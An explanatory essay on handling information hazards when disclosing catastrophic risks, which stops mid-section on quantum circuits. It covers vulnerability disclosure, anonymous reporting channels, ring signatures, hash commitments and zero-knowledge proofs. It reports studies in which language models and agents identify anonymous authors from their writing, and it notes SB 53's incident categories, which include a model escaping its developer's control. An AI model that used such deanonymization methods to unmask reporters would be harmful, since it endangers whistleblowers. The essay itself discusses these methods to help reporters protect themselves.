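# Handling information hazards in risk disclosure: private panels, anonymous reporting and restricted lists of dangerous risks

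## What an information hazard is, and why reporting one is hard

An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal virus and a blueprint for a nuclear weapon. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term in *Information Hazards* and classified more than thirty types, some grave and some as minor as a spoiled ending. False information can also do harm, but Bostrom excluded it because its dangers are mostly obvious.

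People generally presume that knowledge is good, and Bostrom does not dispute this. Still, many ordinary practices deliberately keep people from knowing something. Courts shield jurors from gossip about the case, and drug trials keep patients from learning who received the placebo.

People cannot reduce a risk they have never heard of, but publicizing a serious hazard also informs anyone who would like to use it. *How to disclose a new x-risk?* (harsimony, 2022) raised this problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many contributors study existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, or "x-risks" for short). The poster had no such risk to report, but wanted to know the right policy in advance, and whether there was a group that could receive a finding and alert the relevant experts. Joseph Bloom replied with some ideas but knew of no existing documentation.

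### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom classifies information hazards both by the form in which the information is communicated and by the harm it does. The form matters more for disclosure because it determines what a careful reporter would have to leave out.

A family hiding a biscuit tin from a small child could face three kinds of information hazard. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as "the tin is behind the rice on the top shelf". With an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to raise the risk. If the child had always assumed that there were no biscuits in the house, hearing "there are biscuits in the kitchen" would be enough for her to find the tin herself. An attention hazard is a risk created by drawing notice to information, even if it is already public. The child might have ignored a tin in plain view for months, until a parent announced that nobody was to touch it.

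The same distinctions apply to weapons. Bostrom's example of an idea hazard is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Showing that something is possible also helps imitators, who no longer have to wonder whether their effort will be wasted. So an editor who cuts the numbers and diagrams from a dangerous report removes the data hazard but may leave the idea hazard.

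Attention hazards arise because an attacker has many ways to do harm and must search for the effective ones. Defenders who publicly concentrate on their worst weaknesses do part of that search for the attacker. Bostrom accepts that the better defenders focus, the more useful their conclusions may be to attackers. This concern applies especially to a list of the most dangerous known risks, because it is so narrowly focused.

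Secrecy can itself create risk, because an adversary who notices someone concealing an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and put more work into it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's "rather dull" memoir of the British security service, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Two of Bostrom's other types of information hazard concern the person who does the reporting. A knowing-too-much hazard is the danger that having certain information makes someone a target. A signaling hazard arises when an act reveals, or seems to reveal, something about the person who does it. For example, able researchers avoid some subjects that attract cranks because they fear looking like cranks themselves. A person who writes to strangers about a coming catastrophe runs both risks.

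Reporters will also often be unsure whether what they have is an information hazard. *What are information hazards?* (2020), an explainer written for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe, because the definition requires only a risk of harm. Without some limit, the term would cover all of biology, and Convergence Analysis prefers "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm and the possibility merely seems worth bearing in mind.

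Yudkowsky (2022), in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, would narrow Bostrom's term, keeping "infohazard" for information that a person would rather not hear for their own sake, such as the ending of a half-read novel. Reading the DNA sequence of smallpox does the reader no harm, but society would be better off if nobody had it. Yudkowsky settled on "exfohazard" for this second kind, adapting a reader's suggestion. One commenter, who had earlier proposed "cognitohazard" for information that harms the knower, replied that people in biodefence use the broad sense and that Bostrom should keep the term. Convergence Analysis also treats harm to the knower as a subset of information hazards. This disagreement is about labels, and whichever one is used, the findings that are hard to report are the ones that endanger other people.

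Bostrom catalogues these harms but expressly does not weigh them against the benefits of information. How far to suppress a dangerous truth depends partly on moral views, as the EA Forum's *Information hazard* page points out, and partly on what suppression would achieve. Computer security has the longest practical experience with what suppression achieves.

### How researchers report flaws in software

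A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that an attacker can exploit. Researchers find them constantly, and each finder faces a small version of harsimony's dilemma. They usually handle it through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which means telling the people who can fix a flaw before telling the public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such disclosures since 1988 and explains the practice in its *CERT Guide to CVD*.

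The phases below follow CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell*, which adapts an international standard, and *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* by HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find flaws.

1. A researcher discovers the flaw.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the product, or to a third-party coordinator if necessary.
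3. An analyst checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against the other reports waiting.
4. The vendor develops and tests a remedy, ideally a software patch.
5. The public learns of the flaw and the remedy together.
6. Users install the patch.

The order of the phases matters because a warning without a remedy can make things worse. CERT/CC warns that if the public learns of a problem when nobody can offer a specific course of action, adversaries may have the advantage until a fix arrives. It acknowledges that the phases don't settle every case. It calls disclosure a "wicked problem" with no optimal formula for minimising harm, and stresses that coordinated disclosure is "a process, not an event".

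According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, standard practice gives the vendor up to 90 days to ship a patch before the finder discloses the flaw publicly, a norm that Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero made popular. Disclosure alerts users to protect themselves, and the prospect of it gives a slow vendor a reason to hurry.

Artificial intelligence has strained this arrangement. The security expert Himanshu Anand wrote in 2026 that the 90-day norm rests on assumptions that no longer hold, including that whoever finds a bug is probably the only person who has found it. The number of findings has also grown. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported in July that Anthropic's Glasswing programme had turned up 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and that 90.6% of those checked so far were real.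 The volunteers and small teams who maintain such projects cannot fix flaws at that rate, so Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy commits the company to seek agreement on a sustainable pace before it sends one project a large batch. The policy also sets new timelines for flaws reported from January 1, 2027, while the 90-day deadline still applies to earlier reports.

Even so, the basic bargain is attractive, and people have suggested extending it to catastrophic risks. One answer in *How to disclose a new x-risk?* proposed the rule "disclose in the manner which maximally advantages good actors over bad actors", which it said would usually mean something close to software practice.

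### What changes when the risk is catastrophic

In a hypothetical case, an engineer checking a dam's old drawings finds a flaw that every dam of the same design must share. Someone who understood the flaw could use it to flood the towns below. The firm that designed the dams closed decades ago, and they now belong to utilities and governments in several countries. Strengthening even one would take years.

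Her first difficulty is that she has no single party to report to. A software vendor wrote the code, can verify a reported flaw, and can send a fix to every customer. The law may also give the vendor duties. Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, reporting obligations with limits of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days took effect on September 11, 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*. No one has that role for the dams. The engineer could write to each owner in turn, but each letter is another chance for the secret to leak, and if one owner panics and goes public, the towns below all the other dams will be in danger. If the danger lay in a widely available technique, or in nature, there would be no owners to write to.

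In practice, a reporter in this position falls back on writing to individual experts. The answer that recommended software practice also addressed people's reluctance to do this. Its writer expected that specialists would far rather be pestered with a mistaken worry than see a real hazard spread widely because the finder was too nervous to contact them. That is reassuring, but the approach still depends on the finder picking the right expert and on that expert knowing what to do next.

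Repairs are also harder outside software. A vendor can copy a finished patch a million times at almost no cost, whereas each dam needs its own scaffolding, money and time. Some risks may have no repair at all. Repairs can also reveal the flaw. Attackers compare patched software with the old version to learn what was wrong, and the exploits in The Decoder's headline came from such a comparison. If builders started reinforcing the same part of three dams of the same design, an attentive observer would learn a good deal about the flaw without reading the engineer's report.

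The deadline works least well here. A finder who publishes a software flaw on day 91 does some damage, but users can switch the product off or install a late patch, and other vendors take later deadlines more seriously. If the engineer publishes on day 91, people downstream are in danger until every dam is fixed. The owners know she would never want to carry out such a threat, so it puts no pressure on them. Setting a later date does not help much, because she could not be confident that publication would be safe on any date. Yet without a deadline the owners have little reason to spend money on repairs, and the flaw may remain unfixed until someone else discovers it.

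Some of the software disclosure routine still makes sense, such as reporting privately before saying anything in public, having someone competent check the claim, and using a trusted coordinator when no vendor exists. The later phases need replacing, and someone has to provide the coordinator.

### A bounty for unknown risks

An unsigned post on the Effective Altruism Forum outlined one such coordinator. The author thought humanity may face existential risks that nobody has noticed yet, and suggested paying people to find and disclose them, much as software companies pay bounties for bugs.

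An organisation, or several together, would keep a public list of known existential risks, each carefully defined. Anyone could report an unlisted risk and be paid if it met published criteria. The author proposed three: how soon the risk could materialise, whether it threatened extinction or a lesser disaster, and whether its likelihood passed some minimum. Sponsors might weigh these differently depending on their ethical views, with some caring most about extinction and others about futures full of suffering. In the comments, the author explained that the list would hold broad categories, such as engineered viruses, and that the bounty was for whole categories nobody had taken seriously. The discussion did not settle how different a new entry would have to be from existing ones.

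The author thought a bounty of $100 million might be reasonable for a risk with more than a 5% chance of occurring each year. The reporter would estimate the risk's likelihood and impact, and the parties would then debate the figures. A prize that large might persuade private backers to fund a search in the hope of sharing the payout. The sponsors would have to leave the money idle or passively invested, because nobody would believe in the bounty if the organisation had already spent the money on something else.

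For findings that are themselves information hazards, the post proposes a second, private list of risks too dangerous to mention in public, though the author hoped it would be empty. A panel would deal privately with the reporter, who could stay anonymous, since knowing who had made a discovery might let outsiders guess what it was. The panel would publish guidance on how to stay anonymous online or by physical mail. The organisation could try to keep the payout secret, which the author expected to be hard, or disclose that it had paid a bounty without saying what for. The panel would also have to decide what to do with the finding. Some risks might call for research, others for a quiet approach to a government or an intelligence agency. For some, the author conceded, the only option might be to hope that nobody else ever made the discovery.

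The author later added a note at the top of the post saying that commenters had thought this was not a good idea, and that the post would stay up so people could read their replies. The replies were more favourable than the note suggests. One commenter, who had spent four years at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research institute in Cambridge, called the idea interesting and warmly endorsed the passage on information hazards. The commenter said that staff there had occasionally thought of something new that might contribute to existential risk and had chosen not to publish it. But the commenter also expected a large number of submissions from cranks and disputes over what counts as an existential risk, and worried that the scheme amounted to a prize for dangerous ideas.

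Another commenter had once begun drafting a public list of far-fetched existential risks. According to the commenter, biosecurity specialists thought even non-technical descriptions of new biological dangers were almost certainly harmful on balance, and they remained sceptical of the list even after the biological part was removed. The commenter came to agree with much of this, partly because a defence that works against many threats at once does not require anyone to list them. The commenter wanted a hotline, rather than a bounty, so that people could take worrying ideas to a trusted expert in the right field.

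The critics objected mainly to paying for new dangers and to inviting the public to think them up. Neither opposed a private channel, such as the hotline, for people who already know of a danger. Thinking about how to build such a channel has not gone far, at least in public. In *niplav's Shortform*, niplav posted a comparable scheme, "Bad Information Hazard Disclosure for Effective Altruists", and described it as the product of four hours of armchair thinking and two hours of discussion, with no literature review.

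### Where the engineer's report can leak

If such a body existed and the engineer decided to write to it, her report could leak at seven points, even if everyone involved meant well.

When a dam specialist reports a catastrophic risk, the earliest hazard is her identity. Her profession and past papers are easy to look up, and anyone who learns that she has made such a report already has most of the idea hazard. If she hides her name, the panel has less reason to believe her and needs proof, but the calculation that would best convince the panel would also be the most useful to an attacker.

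Once the panel has her report, any member could leak it by talking carelessly or losing a laptop. A very small panel reduces that risk but is more likely to have no one who understands dams. The members must then decide how much to tell dam owners, who will not pay for reinforcement unless they know something about the problem. Whatever the owners learn would also help anyone who overhears it find the weakness.

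If the organisation pays someone for reporting a hazard and announces the payment without saying what the hazard is, the public still learns that one exists. If the sum depends on likelihood and impact, as in the bounty proposal, the public also learns roughly how bad it is. The finding then goes onto a restricted list with other dangerous findings, which makes the list a more attractive target for theft.

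Silence can also reveal information. If journalists regularly ask the panel whether it has received any serious reports, and it has always said no, they may infer that it has received one when it declines to comment. People may also suspect a problem if the engineer, who used to publish on this design every year, abruptly stops.

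## How a reporter can make contact and stay anonymous

A reporter can make contact in two stages. In her first message, she says only that she may have found something serious and asks how to discuss it safely, so a stranger who reads it learns nothing that would help anyone cause the harm. She sends the details later, over a channel that both sides trust.

In the thread *How to disclose a new x-risk?*, one biosecurity specialist invited people to get in touch but recommended leaving out specifics at first. Another, who worked on biosecurity at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), linked to a short form that people could fill in with or without their names. The specialist asked them to keep sensitive details out of the form and offered to arrange something more secure, such as a phone call, if needed. Someone in the thread doubted that a prominent expert would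 answer a stranger. The reply was that busy experts would at least know which junior colleague should take the matter on. A message without details can be passed on in this way at little risk.

The chain helps only people who know where it starts. The "infohazard hotline" that one commenter wanted instead of a bounty would spare newcomers from working out whom to message privately. A later, more modest suggestion on the EA Forum was a trusted person whom newcomers to biosecurity could text to ask whether something was an information hazard, or where, if anywhere, they could discuss it.

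Hotline staff need to know roughly what a message concerns before they can route it, but even naming the field can hint at the danger. The engineer who found the flaw in the dams might write: "I am an engineer. I may have found a way that many people could be hurt, and I have told nobody. How can I send you the details?" Staff could then find her a suitable reader after a question or two. Saying that she specializes in dams would save about a day, but it would also reveal much of the idea.

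A reporter also has to decide whether to stay anonymous before she sends anything. If her first message comes from her work email, switching to a secure channel later won't hide her identity, and a phone call would reveal her voice and perhaps her number. The recipient also has to be able to use the channel. *Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) recounts that when Edward Snowden first approached the journalist Glenn Greenwald about surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), Greenwald found encrypted email too annoying to use. Snowden had to go through another journalist, Laura Poitras.

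### An anonymity set of forty

Most whistleblowers hide their names to avoid punishment, and the engineer may have that reason too. But because her name would also help people identify the dams, a panel should keep it secret even if she doesn't mind being known.

Suppose that forty people know a design well enough to have found the flaw a reporter describes. Those forty are her anonymity set, the people who, to an observer, could each be the reporter. Computer scientists often measure such a set in bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of its size, which for forty people is about 5.3. Each yes-or-no fact that halves the group removes one bit, so five or six such facts, such as whether the writer has retired or ever worked abroad, would single her out. Some facts narrow the group further. If her report draws on old drawings held in an archive, and only three of the forty signed the archive's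 visitors' book this year, she is down to about 1.6 bits.

The 5.3 bits also assumes that all forty are equally likely to be the reporter. If she is the best-known expert on the design, an observer might give her a 50% chance and split the rest equally among the other 39. The uncertainty then falls to about 3.6 bits, the same as for twelve or thirteen equally likely suspects, but the observer's first guess is right half the time.

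Better software cannot make this group larger, because the content of the report limits it to forty. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues found the same problem in cases published by Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity. Usually only a few people, and sometimes only one, had known about the wrongdoing. The researchers regard Snowden, who could hide among tens of thousands of NSA technical staff, as a rare exception, and they warn against expecting technology to solve mostly institutional problems.

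Their warning applies less here. An employer accused of wrongdoing usually learns what the accusation is and can then ask who knew, whereas the engineer's report is supposed to stay with the panel. Outsiders who learn only that somebody has written to the panel have no reason to think of dams, so for them the anonymity set is everyone who might plausibly write. Software can do a good deal to keep the engineer hidden in that larger group, and as long as it does, the subject of the report stays hidden too.

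### What a drop box hides

The usual software for anonymous contact is a drop box such as SecureDrop, an open-source system that media organisations use to receive documents from sources and talk to them. Its developers wanted to cut out phone and email companies, because US authorities investigating leaks had been able to obtain records from them in secret. A news organisation that runs its own server can challenge an order before handing anything over. It also has less to hand over. *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025), a talk about the system, argues that journalists cannot reveal a source whose name they never learned.

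A source reaches SecureDrop through Tor, a network that encrypts messages in layers and passes them through several relays. This hides her internet address from the site, and her internet provider can see that she is using Tor but not which site she is visiting. She receives a codename, which she memorises and uses to log back in and read replies. The server stores her files encrypted, and journalists decrypt them on a computer that never goes online.

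SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, which covers an early version of the software, describes several ways a source could still be exposed. An intruder who controlled the server could read codenames and messages as they arrived. Whoever runs the source's local network can tell that she is using Tor. An agency that can watch the whole internet may be able to link her to a particular SecureDrop server, partly from the sizes of the files sent each way. In a leak investigation, it might also compare the people who had read about SecureDrop with those who had used Tor.

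Using Tor can therefore shrink an anonymity set. If the engineer uses it at a utility where nobody else does, her employer can pick her out from its network logs, which also show that the anonymous visitor works on dams. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues give a similar example for the messaging app Signal. If six people have access to a document and only one of them has ever used Signal, that person would be unwise to leak it through the app.

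A drop box also does not remove identifying details from what she submits. A word-processor file may contain her name, a photograph may record where she took it, and if her report arrives the day after she visited the archive, someone may compare its date with the visitors' book. The bounty proposal suggested post as an alternative, but Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues note that the US government records the sender and destination of mail, and that printers can leave identifying marks on a page.

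A reporter's contact is hardest to hide when few other people make contact. *Express* (2019) describes a messaging system for whistleblowers that uses cover traffic, which means that other people send dummy messages an observer cannot distinguish from real ones. News organisations could add a script to their web pages that makes visitors' browsers send these messages automatically. A panel for catastrophic risks would need something similar, because it might receive only a handful of serious reports a decade. A hotline that also answered small questions, such as whether a blog post was safe to publish, would provide some of this cover without new software, because contacting it would not show that someone had a serious risk to report.

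The panel can help by not announcing how a report reached it. OpenNews' *Using SecureDrop Safely*, a training guide, generally advises news organisations not to reveal in a story that they used SecureDrop, because doing so gives anyone hunting for the source something to correlate.

### Signing as one of a group

An anonymous message gives the panel no reason to believe that its writer knows anything about dams. "How to Leak a Secret", a 2001 paper by the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman, offers a partial solution. It introduced the ring signature, which proves that one member of a listed group signed a message without showing which one. In the paper's example, a cabinet member wants to leak a story about the prime minister to a journalist, who must be sure that it comes from someone in the cabinet but must not learn who.

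The method relies on public-key cryptography. Each person in the group has a public function that turns one number into another. Anyone can run it forwards, but only its owner, who holds the matching private key, can run it backwards. Here is a simplified version with three engineers, in which only the last two digits of a sum count.

1. The text of the message determines a target, say 50.
2. The signer picks random inputs for her two colleagues and runs their public functions forwards. She gets 17 and 61, which add up to 78.
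3. To reach the target she needs 72 from her own function, because 78 plus 72 is 150, which ends in 50. She uses her private key to find the input that gives 72.
4. She publishes the message, the three names and the three inputs.

The panel runs all three functions forwards, adds the results and gets 150. Someone in the group must have worked backwards to reach that sum, but the three inputs look equally random. The real scheme replaces the addition with a chain of encryption steps, because a plain sum would be too easy to forge. Each member would produce any given set of inputs with the same probability, so the inputs don't reveal who signed, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

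The engineer's colleagues would not have to agree to this or even know about it. But they would need public keys, and most dam engineers have never made one. *Crypto-Book* (2014) proposed creating keys for people through their social network accounts. It also describes Crypto-Drop, an addition to SecureDrop in which a source signs a document on behalf of a group before submitting it. The journalist can check the signature to see which group it came from.

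That visible group is a drawback when the subject is secret, because a list of the forty people who know a certain dam reveals which dam the report is about. A ring signature therefore belongs in the second stage, with the details. She could instead sign as one of 4,000 civil engineers, which would reveal less if the signature leaked but is a weaker credential. Either signature shows only that the writer belongs to the group. The report may still be wrong, and with the basic scheme the panel cannot tell whether two signed reports come from the same engineer.

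### Recognising a writer from the text

Neither Tor nor a ring signature disguises the way a person writes. Experts have long been able to compare a disputed text with samples of a suspect's writing, but this took time and worked only if someone already suspected the right person. Language models have made the comparison faster and reduced the need to start with the right suspect.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no writing samples. The main test used about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model, named the right reviewer 55% of the time. On a subset of 2,000 reviews, the researchers also gave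 it the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, and its accuracy rose to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

The model's confidence scores were also a good guide to which answers were correct. On recent public texts, answers with a confidence of 25% or more were right 87% of the time. An investigator could ignore the low-confidence answers and act on the rest.

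A writer's risk of being identified depends mostly on how much of their writing the model's training data is likely to include. For comments on Reddit, accuracy was 2% for users who had not posted in that forum over the previous year, and 69% for those with more than 500 posts. The model also identified writers more often from longer texts, succeeding for about 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Both content and style can reveal who wrote a text. When academic reviewers cited their own work, the model named them 80% of the time, compared with 17% when they did not.

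Many dam engineers publish little online, so a language model might not identify one from its training data. But with only forty suspects, an investigator could collect reports by each of them and compare these with the anonymous one. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a way to do this that combines measurements of vocabulary, syntax and readability with a language model's judgement, and needs no specially trained model. Matching is easier when there are fewer candidates. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) matched LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News. When set so that nine in ten of its guesses were correct, their system found 68% of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000.

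Lermen and colleagues also tested agents that could search the web. They took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the obvious identifiers, and asked an agent to identify each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person, and mostly declined to guess about the others. These people had never tried to hide, so the researchers expect most pseudonymous accounts to be harder to identify. A smaller test is closer to the engineer's situation. The agent read partly redacted interviews in which 33 scientists discussed their past research, and it appears to have identified nine of them, although the researchers could not confirm every match.

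Defences are limited so far. *I Am No One* (2026) describes a system that profiles an author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from five writing samples, so that a paraphrase can target those habits. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting a text with AI helps only partly, and deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them. A reporter who uses a model to disguise her report should run it on her own computer, because otherwise she discloses the finding to the company that operates the model.

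These results matter most for the first message, which seems harmless. Anyone who obtains the full report already has the hazardous information, whether or not they can identify the author. The first message is safe only while nobody can tell that a dam specialist sent it, and several people may handle it. It should therefore be short and plain. A panel could avoid prose at this stage by offering a form with a few tick boxes for the broad field, the urgency and whether anyone else knows.

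### What anonymity costs the panel

A panel normally judges a surprising claim partly by who makes it. If the report is anonymous, the panel cannot look up the writer's career or ask former colleagues whether she is careful. A ring signature replaces a little of this information. The next section covers cryptographic ways to prove some claims without revealing them.

Anonymity also makes it harder to follow up with the reporter and to pay her. The panel will have questions, perhaps for months, and a drop box only works if she keeps checking it. If she loses her codename or becomes too afraid to continue, the panel may be left with an incomplete argument that nobody else can finish. The panel also has no way of finding out whom else she has told.

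Anonymous channels also attract bad submissions. *Threat Model* lists several that any stranger could send to SecureDrop, including forged documents, malware and enough large files to overwhelm the staff. Someone with a vague idea about a weakness in dams could also submit it to a hazard panel to see how the panel reacts, and an eager reply would show them that the idea was promising. The safest course is to send everyone the same acknowledgement and initial questions.

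Some reporters may prefer confidentiality to full anonymity. The *Threat model* of GlobaLeaks, another open-source reporting system, distinguishes anonymous users, who connect through Tor and do not tell the recipients who they are, from confidential users, who use an ordinary browser. The system protects what confidential users write, but other parties may log their internet addresses. A panel could offer its own form of confidentiality by letting one member know the reporter's name and check her credentials while the others see only the report. The panel could then believe and reach her more easily, but a court or a thief could get her name from that member.

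### Legal channels in 2026

Governments have begun to set up their own channels for reporting catastrophic risks that arise inside companies developing advanced AI. Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Such incidents include a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

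SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company, and the company must not retaliate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, update the reporter every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

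That channel may offer little anonymity. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, concludes that companies can probably work out who sent an internal report and notes that the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. The risk grows if a company lets only covered employees use the channel, because the pool of possible senders may then be no bigger than the safety team. Employees who report to the state instead aren't guaranteed anonymity or confidentiality. LawAI also notes that the law leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangers, and that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation. An employee can sue for more than that. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments to the bill.

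Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, but the law only requires the office to review developers' reports. All these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government after "strongly" considering the risks to public safety and national security.

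Starting on January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary of incidents, and the Attorney General must produce one of employees' reports. The law requires them to combine and anonymise the information and to leave out anything that would endanger public safety. Combining reports hides little when there are few of them, because in a year with only one incident the summary describes that incident.

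California may soon expand incident reporting. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the governor ordered state agencies in September to prepare recommendations on this and other measures. The recommendations were due on November 16 and were not yet public when Moses wrote.

The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous channel in November 2025 for reporting harmful practices and breaches of the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, a reporter can submit documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox while remaining anonymous. More people qualify than in California. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as well as employees. Legal protection against retaliation began later, on August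 2, 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

Neither system would help the dam engineer, and both would be of little use to an independent researcher who notices a danger in an AI model before it has hurt anyone. California's portal takes reports of incidents, and most of the law's incident categories cover only harm that has already occurred. In Europe, someone with no professional connection to an AI company has to use a separate channel, and the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page requires complainants to identify themselves.

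## How to prove a finding exists without revealing it

Before she trusts anyone with her finding, the engineer who found the flaw in the dams might need evidence that she had it by a certain date, in case a dam fails and people accuse her of inventing the warning afterwards. She can use a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a secret text now and lets anyone check, once it is released, that it hasn't changed. She might also need to convince a panel that doesn't know her name. For that she can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

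### Fixing a text with a hash

Most commitments use a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short code, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. For "hello" they begin 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" they begin 185f8db3, so capitalizing one letter changes the whole code. Anyone can compute the hash of a text quickly. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a long, unpredictable text from its hash, or to find two texts with the same hash.

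To commit to her finding, the engineer would do the following.

1. She writes the finding down, and includes her name if she will want credit for it.
2. She adds a long random number, generated by a computer.
3. She hashes the text and the number together, and publishes the 64 characters somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper's small ads.
4. She stores the text and the number privately. If she loses the number or alters a comma, the hash will no longer match.
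5. When it is safe to do so, she reveals both, and anyone can hash them and compare the result with the published code.

The random number protects her finding against guessing. If she left it out and hashed only a short sentence naming the dam design and the part that fails, an attacker could hash likely sentences until one matched, without having to reverse the hash. With 2,000 designs, 100 parts and 250 ways of phrasing the sentence, there are 50 million candidates. A laptop that hashes a million sentences a second would get through them in 50 seconds, and a match would reveal her finding. If she adds a 256-bit random number, the attacker has to try about 10<sup>77</sup> numbers with every sentence, which no computer could do.

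Once she reveals the text, the commitment proves that those exact words existed by the date of the hash, but not that they are true or that she made only one prediction. A fraudster could publish hashes of 500 predictions, each that a different dam will collapse next year, and reveal only the one that came true. Readers can discount such a hit if they can see how many hashes the same person left unopened. This is one reason to keep commitments on a ledger that never drops an entry, like the one for software flaws in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). An anonymous fraudster could still spread the hashes across many names.

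Until she reveals the text, the hash gives nobody a reason to believe her, because the hash of any other text would look similar. If the dams take decades to repair, she may never be able to publish the text, but she can show it to the panel alone, which can confirm that it has not changed since the date of the hash. The panel could also publish hashes of its own decisions, so that it could show years later that it had warned the owners in a particular month. Outsiders might infer from a new hash that a report had arrived, so the panel would do better to publish one every day, hashing random text when it has nothing to record.

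### Proving a statement without giving the reason

A zero-knowledge proof can give the panel immediate reason to believe a claim. In the small example below, the prover and the checker replace every number with its remainder after division by 77, so 100 becomes 23. The prover's secret number is 10, and she wants to convince the checker that she knows a number whose square is 23 without revealing her number.

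1. The prover picks a random number, say 6, and sends the checker its square, 36.
2. The checker tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the prover sends the 6, and the checker confirms that its square is 36.
4. On tails, she sends her random number multiplied by her secret, which is 60. The checker squares it and gets 3,600, which becomes 58. That should equal 36 times 23, and it does, because 828 also becomes 58.
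5. They repeat this with a new random number each time.

Someone who doesn't know the secret can prepare a first message that lets them answer correctly if the coin lands heads, or one that works for tails, but not one that works for both, because anyone able to give both answers could divide one by the other and get the secret (60 divided by 6 is 10). An impostor therefore has a one in two chance of failing each round, and a less than one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds.

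The checker learns nothing about the secret, because each answer is either a random number or the secret disguised by a random number. A checker who fixed the coin tosses in advance could write an equally convincing exchange without the prover's help, so the real exchange cannot contain information about the secret. Real systems replace 77 with a number hundreds of digits long, because with a number as small as 77 anyone could find the 10 by trying every possibility.

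The prover can work without a live checker by taking the coin tosses from a hash of her own first messages, a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir devised in the 1980s. She can't choose how the hash comes out, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

Newer tools extend this to whole computer programs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a post by a security firm, gives the example of a program that reads two secret numbers and publishes their sum. The proof shows that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but a reader can't tell whether the secret numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Anyone who can write a program that checks a claim can in principle prove the claim this way.

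The engineer claims that a flaw in these dams could flood the towns below, and no program can check that. She would have to prove a narrower claim, such as "I know a set of loads under which this simulation of the dam predicts a collapse". The panel would then have to trust the simulation, which a sceptical owner would question first. The simulation would also identify the dam, so she could send the proof to the panel but could not safely publish it.

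Zero-knowledge proofs suit software and cryptography best, because the dangerous thing there is often a computation. Google tried one in 2026. Many catastrophic risks can't be proven this way. Whether a new virus would spread between people, for example, depends on biology that nobody can yet simulate reliably, so the reporter has to show the evidence to an expert.

### Google's hidden circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and Ethereum payments and much of the traffic on the web. A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to work out a user's private key from the public one, which an ordinary computer could not do in any reasonable time. Nobody has built one that large, so people planning their defences want to know how large it would have to be.

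Researchers answer this by designing a circuit, the list of operations the machine would carry out, and counting its logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are error-corrected units of memory, each made from hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive basic operations, and their number largely determines how long the attack takes.

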